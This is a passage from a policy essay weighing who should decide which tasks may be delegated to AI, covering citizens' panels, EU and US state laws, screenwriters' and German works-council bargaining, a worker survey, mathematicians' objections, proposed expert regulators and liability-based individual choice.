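She would therefore use panels to start public arguments. A minority can cite a panel that came to share its view, and a panel can bring out the main considerations on a new issue before most people have an opinion, which suits AI well. She would even let panels called by citizens decide which of the public's proposals go to parliament. Her argument is strong against panels whose decisions bind everyone on contested questions of value, but it readily allows advisory panels, as long as lawmakers and the public hear the reasons.

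### Tasks that legislatures have already restricted

Legislatures have not waited for this debate to finish. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits ten practices outright. *Chapter II*, an annotated copy of the article, notes that they bind developers and deployers equally and that no safeguard makes them lawful. In summary, nobody in the EU may use an AI system that:

- manipulates people, through deception or techniques they can't perceive, into decisions likely to cause significant harm
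- exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to the same effect
- scores people on their behavior or personal traits, where the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original setting
- predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- builds a facial recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
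- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorts people by biometric data to deduce their race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality
- identifies people remotely in public places in real time for the police, except in narrow cases such as a search for a kidnapping victim
- makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent
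- makes child sexual abuse material.

Companies may not sell these systems in the EU either, except those for live police identification, where the rule covers only use. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if the company is small. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so the police may face less threat of a fine than a business does.

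The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, added the two on sexual images. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which also describes their scope.

Some of these distinctions are very narrow. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a call center may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but Article 5 doesn't stop it from doing the same to customers. An emergency line could therefore check callers' voices for signs of panic, but could not monitor its dispatchers' moods this way except for medical or safety reasons.

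Most of Article 5, however, has little to do with delegation, because scoring citizens or manipulating them into harm would be just as objectionable if clerks did it by hand. The provision on predicting crime is closer to a rule about delegation, because it allows software to support a person's assessment when that assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime. Two American state laws go further and reserve certain work for people.

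Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for support such as keeping records, but must take full responsibility for it. Using it on recorded or transcribed sessions also requires the client's written consent. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, talk with clients therapeutically, detect their emotions, or produce a treatment plan that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

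That covers nearly all the degrees of delegation for one occupation. The act's scope is less clear. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it may not apply when someone confides in a general-purpose chatbot every night.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or change a patient's care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that judgment, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of whoever requested the care. Like the bill in Georgia, the law targets refusals and leaves more room for software that speeds up approvals. A health plan that willfully breaks the law commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, jail or both, and the state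 can also seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law sets no minimum time for the review, so a hurried physician could still approve the software's refusals one after another.

Both state laws were in force at the end of 2025, but federal law can override ("pre-empt") them, and in part it already does. Under a 1974 federal statute, state insurance rules don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large ones do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order itself left the laws in force, since only Congress or the courts can set a state law aside.

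### Lobbying, delay and scandal

These laws show that legislatures can set exact rules for particular tasks. Law is also one way a panel's conclusions could reach developers. Critics doubt that legislatures choose the right tasks or act in time.

The most common complaint about parliaments making this decision is that companies lobby them. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the European digital rights network EDRi, argues that the EU's amending law weakened the AI Act and will embolden industry lobbyists. Small countries that host large companies are especially suspected of yielding to lobbying. Music industry witnesses told an Irish parliamentary committee in November 2026 that people abroad see Ireland as soft on AI regulation because it relies on technology firms, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). The music industry has its own dispute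 with AI companies, and Ireland's reputation doesn't prove that lobbying worked. Still, unlike a parliament, a panel chosen by lot would have no tax revenue or campaign donations to lose.

The delays are easier to document. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties for systems that rank emergency calls won't apply until more than three years later. Those for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products won't apply until August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Meanwhile, Lake County already uses an AI call-taker.

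Passing a law doesn't guarantee enforcement either. About a year after the EU AI Act's first prohibitions took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That could mean companies obeyed or nobody was checking. In July 2026, Ireland's parliament was still considering a bill to create the bodies that enforce the Act there (Oireachtas bill digest, 2026).

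British lawmakers have made similar criticisms of UK law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that AI is developing so fast that governments risk being left behind, and it calls the existing law "patchy and confused". It also finds that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the often weaker organizations that deploy their systems. The committee's 20 recommendations include duties for developers and a ban on inferring emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

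When legislatures do move quickly, it is often because of a scandal. The EU's ban on sexual images followed an outcry in January 2026 over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualized pictures of real women and children. EDRi accepts that the harm is real but calls the ban rushed. Lawmakers bypassed the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. They also did not stop European companies from exporting systems that are illegal in the EU.

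A law that follows a scandal may still be a good law, but some harms never cause a scandal. If speech recognition on emergency lines makes callers with strong accents wait a little longer, year after year, no single case is likely to reach the front page. A panel that heard from such callers might notice the problem, but only if someone had convened it to look at emergency lines.

### Ireland's parliament asks for an assembly

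Some legislators themselves want a citizens' assembly. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI first asked for one in December 2025, among the 85 recommendations of its first interim report. According to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025), the assembly would provide "inclusive public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics".

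The committee asked again in its second report, on 9 June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, gave his reasons in *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from his party, Fine Gael, which is in government. He said that AI will affect every sector and that earlier Irish assemblies had helped with complex problems and "generated real momentum for action". He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs, and a youth council's finding that children as young as 13 worry about it.

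Lafont's argument allows this kind of panel, because parliament would keep the decision. But the committee can only recommend. In October the government planned a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister (The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026)). On 3 November Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, as The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reported. He said it would consider how the country should deal with the transformation that AI brings. To get an answer as precise as the Illinois law on therapy, the government would have to ask the assembly a much narrower question.

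## The case for those who do the work or depend on it

Some people think the right to decide whether a task may be delegated to AI belongs to those with a direct stake in it: the workers who do it, the profession that sets its standards, and the patients, claimants or callers who depend on it. They object that lotteries and elections give a dispatcher who may lose her job no more say over the county's bot than a neighbor who will never call the emergency line.

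Few of the people who do the work or depend on it have much say today. In a survey by JFF, an American non-profit that works on jobs and training, 56% of workers said their employers had not consulted them about the use of AI tools in their work (*Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing*).

### Who counts as affected

The underlying idea, which political theorists call the principle of affected interests, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains what seems wrong when a developer or a county manager decides alone, since neither will be on the call when the bot mishears an address.

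Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it covers far too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. The theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can list the people a decision affects without knowing which options are available and which one will win. A safe list would have to include everyone whom any option might affect, which Goodin thought would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Even the county's bot affects taxpayers, drivers passing through and ambulance crews in the next county.

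One repair is to give people power in proportion to their stakes, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010. But the result depends on how the stakes are estimated. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the county has 60 dispatchers, who each stand to lose $30,000 on average, and 500,000 residents, for whom a shorter wait is worth $2 each. The dispatchers' stakes come to $1.8 million and the residents' to $1 million, so the dispatchers get about 64% of the votes. If the shorter wait is worth $8 to each resident, the dispatchers' share falls to about 31%. Whoever estimates the value of a shorter wait therefore largely decides the vote, and that value is part of what people disagree about.

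Another fix is to count only people who are subject to the decision and can't easily escape it. That includes a dispatcher whose employer orders her to use the software, and a claimant whose benefits office runs every application through it. It leaves out the software company, which would only lose a sale. This version is easier to apply, but it doesn't settle how to divide power between the dispatcher and the caller. Existing instruments mostly avoid that problem by giving rights only to workers.

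### The screenwriters' contract

The best-known example is the contract between the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, and the Hollywood studios. ChatGPT came out a few months before the two sides were due to negotiate a new contract in 2023. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, AI was one factor in the 148-day strike that followed.

The resulting agreement between the studios and writers set out who could decide to use AI. A writer could use it if the company consented, but the company could not require it. Companies also had to tell writers when any material they provided came from AI. Showbiz411 reproduced the guild's summary of the agreement under the headline *A.I. Banned*, although the agreement did not ban AI.

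The most inventive part of the agreement was its definition of "writer" and "literary material", which excludes AI systems and their output. Rewriting a script normally pays less than writing one, and the rewriter may have to share the credit. But if a producer generates a draft with a chatbot and hires someone to fix it, the draft doesn't count, so the company has to treat that person as the first writer. This removes much of the reason to generate the draft. The agreement doesn't clearly stop a studio from filming a script generated entirely by AI, but that would be a risky investment because US copyright law protects only human authorship.

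The 2023 agreement expired on 1 May 2026. By then the writers' guild and the studios had settled on its successor, after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The new agreement keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must now notify the guild. The guild can then ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers, but the clause doesn't let it refuse the license (WGA, *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*).

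Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The main gains were in health insurance, with a projected $321 million in extra contributions, and the guild accepted a four-year term to get them. The AI rules therefore stand until May 2030 unless both sides agree to reopen them. A union bargains over many issues at once, so how far its members resist AI depends partly on what else they need that year. This is reasonable for the writers, but it makes union bargaining an odd way for a society to decide what AI systems should write.

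Bargaining also covers few people. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, which helps explain why unions want legislation too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, planned to draft model laws on AI for the states.

### German works councils

German employees can get a say over new technology without going on strike. In any private workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff may elect a works council, whose powers the Works Constitution Act sets out subject by subject. (Public employees elect similar bodies under separate laws.)

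German works councils have their strongest power over software when it can monitor employees. An employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce a technical system "designed" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court has long read this to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Much workplace software qualifies because it logs who did what and when. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision. Each side appoints half of the board, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote.

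In 2021 the German parliament added three provisions on AI:

- The employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss the effects on employees.
- When the council has to assess an AI system, it may bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, without first proving that it needs one.
- The council's rights over the criteria for hiring, transfers and dismissals still apply when AI draws up the criteria.

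With its own expert, the council need not rely on the seller's account of the system.

A German works council can veto monitoring but not delegation itself. If an insurer wants a bot to answer its customers, the council can insist on limits to what the system records about the remaining staff, but it can't require that a human answer the phone. The insurer can go ahead, although if the change is large enough it must negotiate with the council, which can force it to compensate those who lose their jobs.

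A 2024 case in Hamburg shows that a works council's power to stop employees from using AI can depend on whether the employer monitors that use. A manufacturer let its employees use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, and its works council went to court to stop this. The labor court sided with the company because the employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts, and so had introduced no means of monitoring them. The ruling did not depend on how much of their work the employees were delegating, which may have been a great deal.

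Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, though those with one tend to be large. Still, a council's rights apply before a system is running, whereas the dispatchers' union in Onondaga County went to court only after the county had bought its bot.

### What workers want to hand over

Unions and councils speak for workers as a group, and their demands may differ from what individuals want. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers directly in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The Stanford researchers used the US Labor Department's database of occupations to select tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. They recruited participants through two online work platforms and LinkedIn between January and May 2025, and kept the 104 occupations with at least ten participants each. That left 1,500 workers and 844 tasks.

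Participants first talked aloud about their work and how they saw AI. They then rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. Before rating, they had to consider how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. They scored how much they wanted AI to do the whole task for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), and then placed the task on a "Human Agency Scale":

- **H1:** the AI agent handles the task alone.
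- **H2:** the agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- **H3:** the agent and the human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent can't complete the task without human input.
- **H5:** the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Separately, 52 AI experts judged what the technology could do at the time.

Workers gave 46.1% of the tasks an average score above 3, which the researchers count as wanting automation. Few tasks drew strong feelings either way, with about 7% averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

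Workers' wishes to have tasks automated correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' ratings of what AI could do. Shao and colleagues use the two ratings to sort tasks into four zones, including a "green light" zone of tasks that AI can do and workers want it to do, and a "red light" zone of tasks that it can do but workers would rather keep. They also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, and about 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

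On the agency scale, equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, and for 47.5% the workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The researchers describe the workers' choices as desired levels, but they asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to do the task effectively, so some of the gap may come from different beliefs about AI rather than different wishes.

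The averages also rest on few answers, at most about eight per task. And the survey asked only the people who do each task. For example, it asked credit analysts, but not loan applicants, whether AI should judge loan applications.

### The mathematicians' protest

The experts rated only two of the 104 occupations, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, as consisting mainly of H5 tasks. That judgment about mathematics lasted little more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most famous in mathematics.

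Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, including himself. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object that companies treat these problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value solving them mainly because it leads to understanding. Normally a new proof is followed by years of talks and simplifications, until a student can learn the ideas from a textbook. The signatories fear that a flood of hurried AI proofs could disrupt this process, leave earlier authors without credit and stifle new ideas.

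A task such as proving a theorem can serve two purposes, and AI may achieve one while damaging the other. People who do the work are well placed to notice this, though an outsider might easily miss it. The same might be true of a junior lawyer's research or a medical student's first diagnoses.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but it gave them no power over the companies. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed scripts. Most mathematicians don't work for AI companies, and anyone may attempt an open problem, so they had little to withhold. They can still set rules for their own journals, departments and prizes, and some had already begun to organize. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he co-wrote the earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) to defend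 the discipline's autonomy. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Others launched an Association for Human Mathematics in the week of the medalists' protest, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

The medalists also do not speak for everyone in the field. Tim Gowers, another Fields medalist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians can study AI's proofs together as they already do with very long human ones (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that the companies' goals are misaligned but thinks the profession's are too, because it has not nurtured its students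 and ideas as carefully as the declaration suggests. If he is right, a profession's leaders may be defending an ideal that its junior members have never experienced. A society that gave mathematicians the right to decide would still have to settle which mathematicians should hold it.

### Washington State's task force

Governments often deal with competing interests by putting representatives of each group on one body. In 2024 Washington State's legislature created a 19-seat task force on AI. The state Attorney General's Office lists its members as nine legislators and other public officials, four people from industry, four from community groups, one academic and one trade unionist, Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council.

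These members represented organizations or groups, unlike the lay residents on the panel that met in Snohomish County, in the same state. Such roles can overlap, as when the seat for the LGBTQ+ community went to a senior director at the software company Salesforce. No seat was reserved for patients or people who claim benefits.

The task force was fairly open. Its subcommittees held more than 75 meetings, and it sent draft recommendations to more than 300 interested parties before voting in public. It made 11 recommendations over two years, and by July 2026 the legislature had enacted four of them in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026).

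Labor did less well. At the last meeting, on 24 April 2026, the task force adopted only two new recommendations, for a permanent advisory body and for rules on companion chatbots. Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026) describes two labor proposals that failed. It is a machine-written summary that gets even the day of the week wrong, so the vote counts may not be exact:

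- **Notice:** the state would have had to give unions six months' notice of consequential changes involving generative AI. This failed by 8 votes to 9, with one abstention.
- **Bargaining:** public employees would have gained stronger rights to bargain over the adoption of AI. This failed by 3 votes to 12.

The bargaining proposal addressed a gap in the timing of negotiations. Washington's public agencies must already negotiate over changes to wages, hours and working conditions. But April Sims, the president of the state labor council, said that for new technology those talks happen only after the system is in place (Spokane Public Radio's *WA Legislature to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025)). A bill to move the talks earlier had passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate.

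Carter told the task force that workers needed a say before the decision was made, and recalled how her union had helped when new technology arrived in her earlier job as a pharmacy technician. Opponents replied that bargaining could delay useful tools, such as software that finds leaks faster. Some members also complained that the draft didn't clearly define when an agency would have to bargain (Citizen Portal's *Task force debates extending bargaining rights when AI affects wages and evaluations* (2026)). That complaint seems fair, since almost any software affects somebody's performance review.

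A third labor idea was to set guidelines for AI in the workplace. The task force had supported them, but Brewer (2026) records in *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* that lawmakers rejected an amendment to add them to a bill on AI grants.

Patients got more than workers did, though perhaps less than the task force wanted. It had recommended that only qualified clinicians decide to deny, delay or modify care. The law that passed stops insurers from denying coverage *solely* on the basis of an AI assessment, according to GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026). As in California, a clinician's hurried sign-off might satisfy the law. At a Seattle event on the final report, Yuki Ishizuka of the Attorney General's Office said the measures that passed were narrower, and the harm to consumers was clearer in those areas.

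The notice proposal lost by one vote. Industry had four seats and labor had one, and a slightly different allocation might have reversed the result. This is a weakness of stakeholder bodies, because there is no neutral formula for how many seats each group should get, and whoever allocates them has a large influence on what the body concludes.

### Protecting jobs at others' expense

The obvious objection to letting workers decide is that they will protect their own jobs even when that harms other people. For example, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024, partly over automation, and their contract bars fully automated terminals there until 2030. Importers and shoppers, who bear much of the cost of slower ports, had no part in the negotiations. Similarly, dispatchers might reject a bot that would spare thousands of callers a long wait.

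Defenders of workers' rights can reply that excluding the dispatchers still leaves people with their own interests in charge, since the manager has a budget to meet and the vendor has a product to sell. Workers also know things that managers and vendors don't. In Washington, supporters of the labor proposals pointed to payroll errors that followed the state's introduction of new personnel software.

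The Stanford survey gives some further support. Workers wanted automation for nearly half of their tasks, even after the researchers had prompted them to think about losing their jobs. Fear of losing one's job correlated only weakly with wanting automation (−0.22). Asked how they imagined using AI, 28% of participants voiced some concern or negative feeling. About 6% of all participants mentioned job replacement, and almost twice as many doubted that AI was accurate or reliable enough. But the answers didn't affect anyone's job, and people may be more protective when their vote could save theirs.

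A more practical reply is to separate the job from the task, as German law partly does by making employers compensate those who lose out. If the county guaranteed the dispatchers' jobs and pay and then asked them about the bot again, any remaining objections would more likely be about the callers. The county could pay for the guarantee out of what the bot saves.

The dispatchers would still be deciding for callers who had no say. Germany offers a partial model for including them. Since 2004, patient organizations have sent representatives to the committee that decides which treatments the country's public health insurance covers. They may speak and make proposals, but they can't vote. This works for patients with lasting illnesses because they have organizations to represent them, but most people who will need an ambulance next year don't know it yet, so they have no such organization.

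## The case for expert regulators, and the case for individual choice

There are two alternatives to having lay people decide together. Experts and regulators could decide which tasks may be delegated, much as aviation authorities decide which aircraft may fly. Or there could be no common decision, and each person could delegate what they like and pay for any harm that results.

### Regulators for AI

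By July 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each called for an expert body to check the most capable AI models. Each had a different existing regulator in mind, according to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei wants an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release immediately. Sam Altman wants an American-led forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis prefers a body like FINRA, the regulator that American stockbrokers fund and the federal government oversees.

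In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that Congress create a regulator with perhaps five members. It could investigate companies, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, and courts could review its decisions.

These bodies would mostly judge models rather than tasks, but the arguments for them apply to tasks too. Someone has to measure whether a system is safe, some of the evidence is dangerous to publish, and incidents need a response before a panel can meet.

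### Measuring whether a system is safe

Aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl (2026) propose similar limits for AI in *Bounding the Black Box*. An authority first sets the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of situations the limit covers. Engineers then sample the system's behavior to calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is below the limit. The engineers don't need access to the model's internal workings, many of which developers keep secret.

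A simplified version of the second stage shows why it takes expertise. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a county's bot misses fewer than one emergency in 20,000 calls, they would therefore need about 60,000 calls in a row without a miss. Even a perfect record on the 35,000 calls that Lake County's AI call-taker handled would rule out only error rates above about one in 12,000.

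The tests also have to resemble real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of harmful requests, with the meaning unchanged, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Lay members could not design and run such tests themselves after a few weekends of learning.

The people who run the test need not be the ones who set the limit. Levy and Perl keep the first stage separate because they consider it a value judgment.

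### Evidence too dangerous to share

If evaluators find that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, the details that would convince a panel would also help an attacker. Panels often question witnesses in public. Sunstein suggests that his commission might write its first report on risks in two versions, one classified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

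Evaluators could tell a panel that a model had crossed a danger threshold without explaining how. The panel's members would have to trust the evaluators, but so would most members of a parliament. The argument from secrecy also covers only a small share of the tasks that people might delegate. For example, a vendor might object to a county telling its residents everything about how a bot handles noise complaints, but the disclosure wouldn't endanger anyone.

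### Dividing the work

The August 2026 forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a compromise. Citizens' assemblies would state what a society values and how much risk it will accept. When something goes wrong, specialists would find out why, since this requires speed and specialized knowledge. Officials would choose the emergency response within limits an assembly had set in advance, and the assembly would later review their choice.

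In the county with the bot, residents might let it miss at most one emergency in 20,000 calls. They might also let officials switch it off at any time, but never give it extra kinds of call during a crisis. If the bot missed a heart attack, engineers would examine the recording and the software, and officials would decide that night whether to keep it running. A panel would review their decision some months later.

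Bounds like these would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models because it feared cyberattacks. Axios calls these interventions "improvised regulation".

Deciding what to measure involves value judgments, which complicates the post's assumption that citizens can settle the values and leave the facts to specialists. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes two steps in measuring engineering risk: people connect their values to things they can observe, then use probabilities to handle the uncertainty. The first step involves choices that a panel would care about if it knew of them.

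For example, suppose a tenth of callers have strong accents, and the bot misses one emergency in 4,000 of their calls but only one in 36,000 of everyone else's. The average is one in 20,000, so the bot meets the residents' limit, although callers with strong accents face nine times the risk. An engineer who reports only the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, that this difference doesn't matter. Deciding whether a caller who gives up counts as a failure is a similar judgment.

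Finding the cause of a failure raises a similar problem. Perhaps the bot recognized the heart attack and transferred the call, but nobody answered because the county had cut its night staff. A software engineer might conclude that the bot worked and look no further. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that harms from AI arise from technology and social arrangements together, so purely technical experts can't replace people who understand both, which here would mean including a dispatcher among the specialists.

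The citizens' half of the work also involves facts. The post's example of an assembly setting values is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies. Its members could hardly have done that without judging which policies would work.

The division is still a useful default, but the two groups need to talk to each other while the specialists design the tests. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) finds that Americans have largely set safety limits for critical systems through deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and criticizes AI developers for now seeking to set them alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gave one company 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public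 or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

Many experts don't want developers to have this power either. In a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

### How fast a list of tasks goes out of date

A panel can take most of a year to produce its report, and AI can change a great deal in that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the AI agents used by the company's own researchers finish a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks.

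Suppose a panel had decided in March that only people may do research tasks that take two to four hours, because agents failed at more than three-quarters of them. That reason would have been much weaker by October.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds the caveat that the mix of tasks changed too. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to hand over, so the models may have improved less than the figures suggest. Success also varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An entry such as "AI research" would therefore be too broad even for an up-to-date list.

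Lists can also become too permissive as AI improves. It may be safe to let a weak agent manage a company's computer accounts because it can do little with them, but unsafe to give a much more capable agent the same access. Other entries rarely need revision. A society that bars AI from sentencing criminals because a person should answer for the sentence has no reason to lift the ban when the software improves.

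For tasks where competence does matter, a panel could set conditions instead of listing tasks. It might recommend that a bot may take a type of call alone once an independent test shows that it misses fewer than one emergency in 20,000 for every group of callers, and that the calls go back to people if the rate rises. The same rule would work whether the bot was poor or excellent. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis similarly proposes that benchmark scores define which models his standards body reviews, and that the body update its tests perhaps every quarter. California, New York and Illinois have also avoided task lists in their laws on the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

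Conditions go out of date more slowly than lists, but they still go out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that models reach the top of benchmarks, which then can no longer distinguish between them, and that a certificate from one date means little for a system that keeps changing. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Conditions also need clear definitions. Lorica asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover a coding agent that improves part of the training process (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026).

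Somebody therefore has to keep the conditions up to date. A regulator or a standing citizens' body with expert staff could do it, but experts would struggle with the pace too. According to The Rundown AI, the day after OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A regulator with 30 days to review a model, as in Hassabis's plan, might miss such errors.

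### Weaknesses of an expert regulator

A regulator needs people who can test the best models, and most people with that skill work for the companies it would regulate. It also needs money, which in Hassabis's plan would come mostly from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what "safe" means. According to Axios, critics also fear that the largest companies could use complex rules to shut out smaller rivals.

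Political pressure is another risk. Sunstein would like his commission to be independent of the president, but after recent Supreme Court decisions he doubts Congress can make it so. He suggests the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but admits nobody could enforce the promise.

Even an honest and well-funded regulator might answer too narrow a question. The Council on Foreign Relations says the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis himself writes that questions about values and meaning cannot be left to "technologists alone", but he presents them as questions that will remain once the technical problems are solved. The county can't postpone them, because its engineers can't say whether the bot has passed until they know how many missed emergencies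 are acceptable.

### The argument for individual choice

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. On this view, someone who wants an AI system to plan her meals or write her wedding speech needs no permission from a panel, a parliament or a regulator. Anyone who thinks she is losing something valuable is free to tell her so.

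People also want very different things, as Lubars and Tan found, so a single rule would frustrate many of them. When people choose separately, they can learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a bad collective rule affects everyone at once.

Liability is supposed to deal with harm to others. Suppose a private ambulance company considers a bot that would save it $8 a call. The bot misses one emergency in 20,000 calls, and each miss would cost the company $500,000 in damages. Damages would average $25 a call, so the company keeps its human call-takers without a regulator telling it to. If the bot improved to one miss in 100,000 calls, the average would fall to $5 and the company would switch, without anyone having to revise a list of which tasks may be delegated.

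Courts can apply this idea to AI without new laws. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travelers. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers.

### Being subject to someone else's AI

Mill's principle protects choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, which excludes many of the most disputed uses of AI. Levy and Perl begin with software that decides who gets a loan, whom the police investigate and whether a car brakes in time. The applicant, the suspect and the pedestrian bear the consequences of someone else's choice to delegate.

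Liability protects these people only if they can prove what happened. The Air Canada passenger had a screenshot, but a rejected loan applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone that a person would have approved her. If only one victim in ten could prove that the ambulance company's bot was at fault, the company's average cost would drop from $25 a call to $2.50, and it would adopt the bot that misses one emergency in 20,000.

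Defenders of individual choice can argue that lenders should disclose their use of AI, so that applicants who dislike it can go elsewhere. This works where there are many lenders and they use different systems. If most lenders buy the same software, an applicant will face the same mistake at most banks. And if a county uses a bot to handle emergencies, residents who dislike it have no other service to turn to.

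### Pressure from competitors

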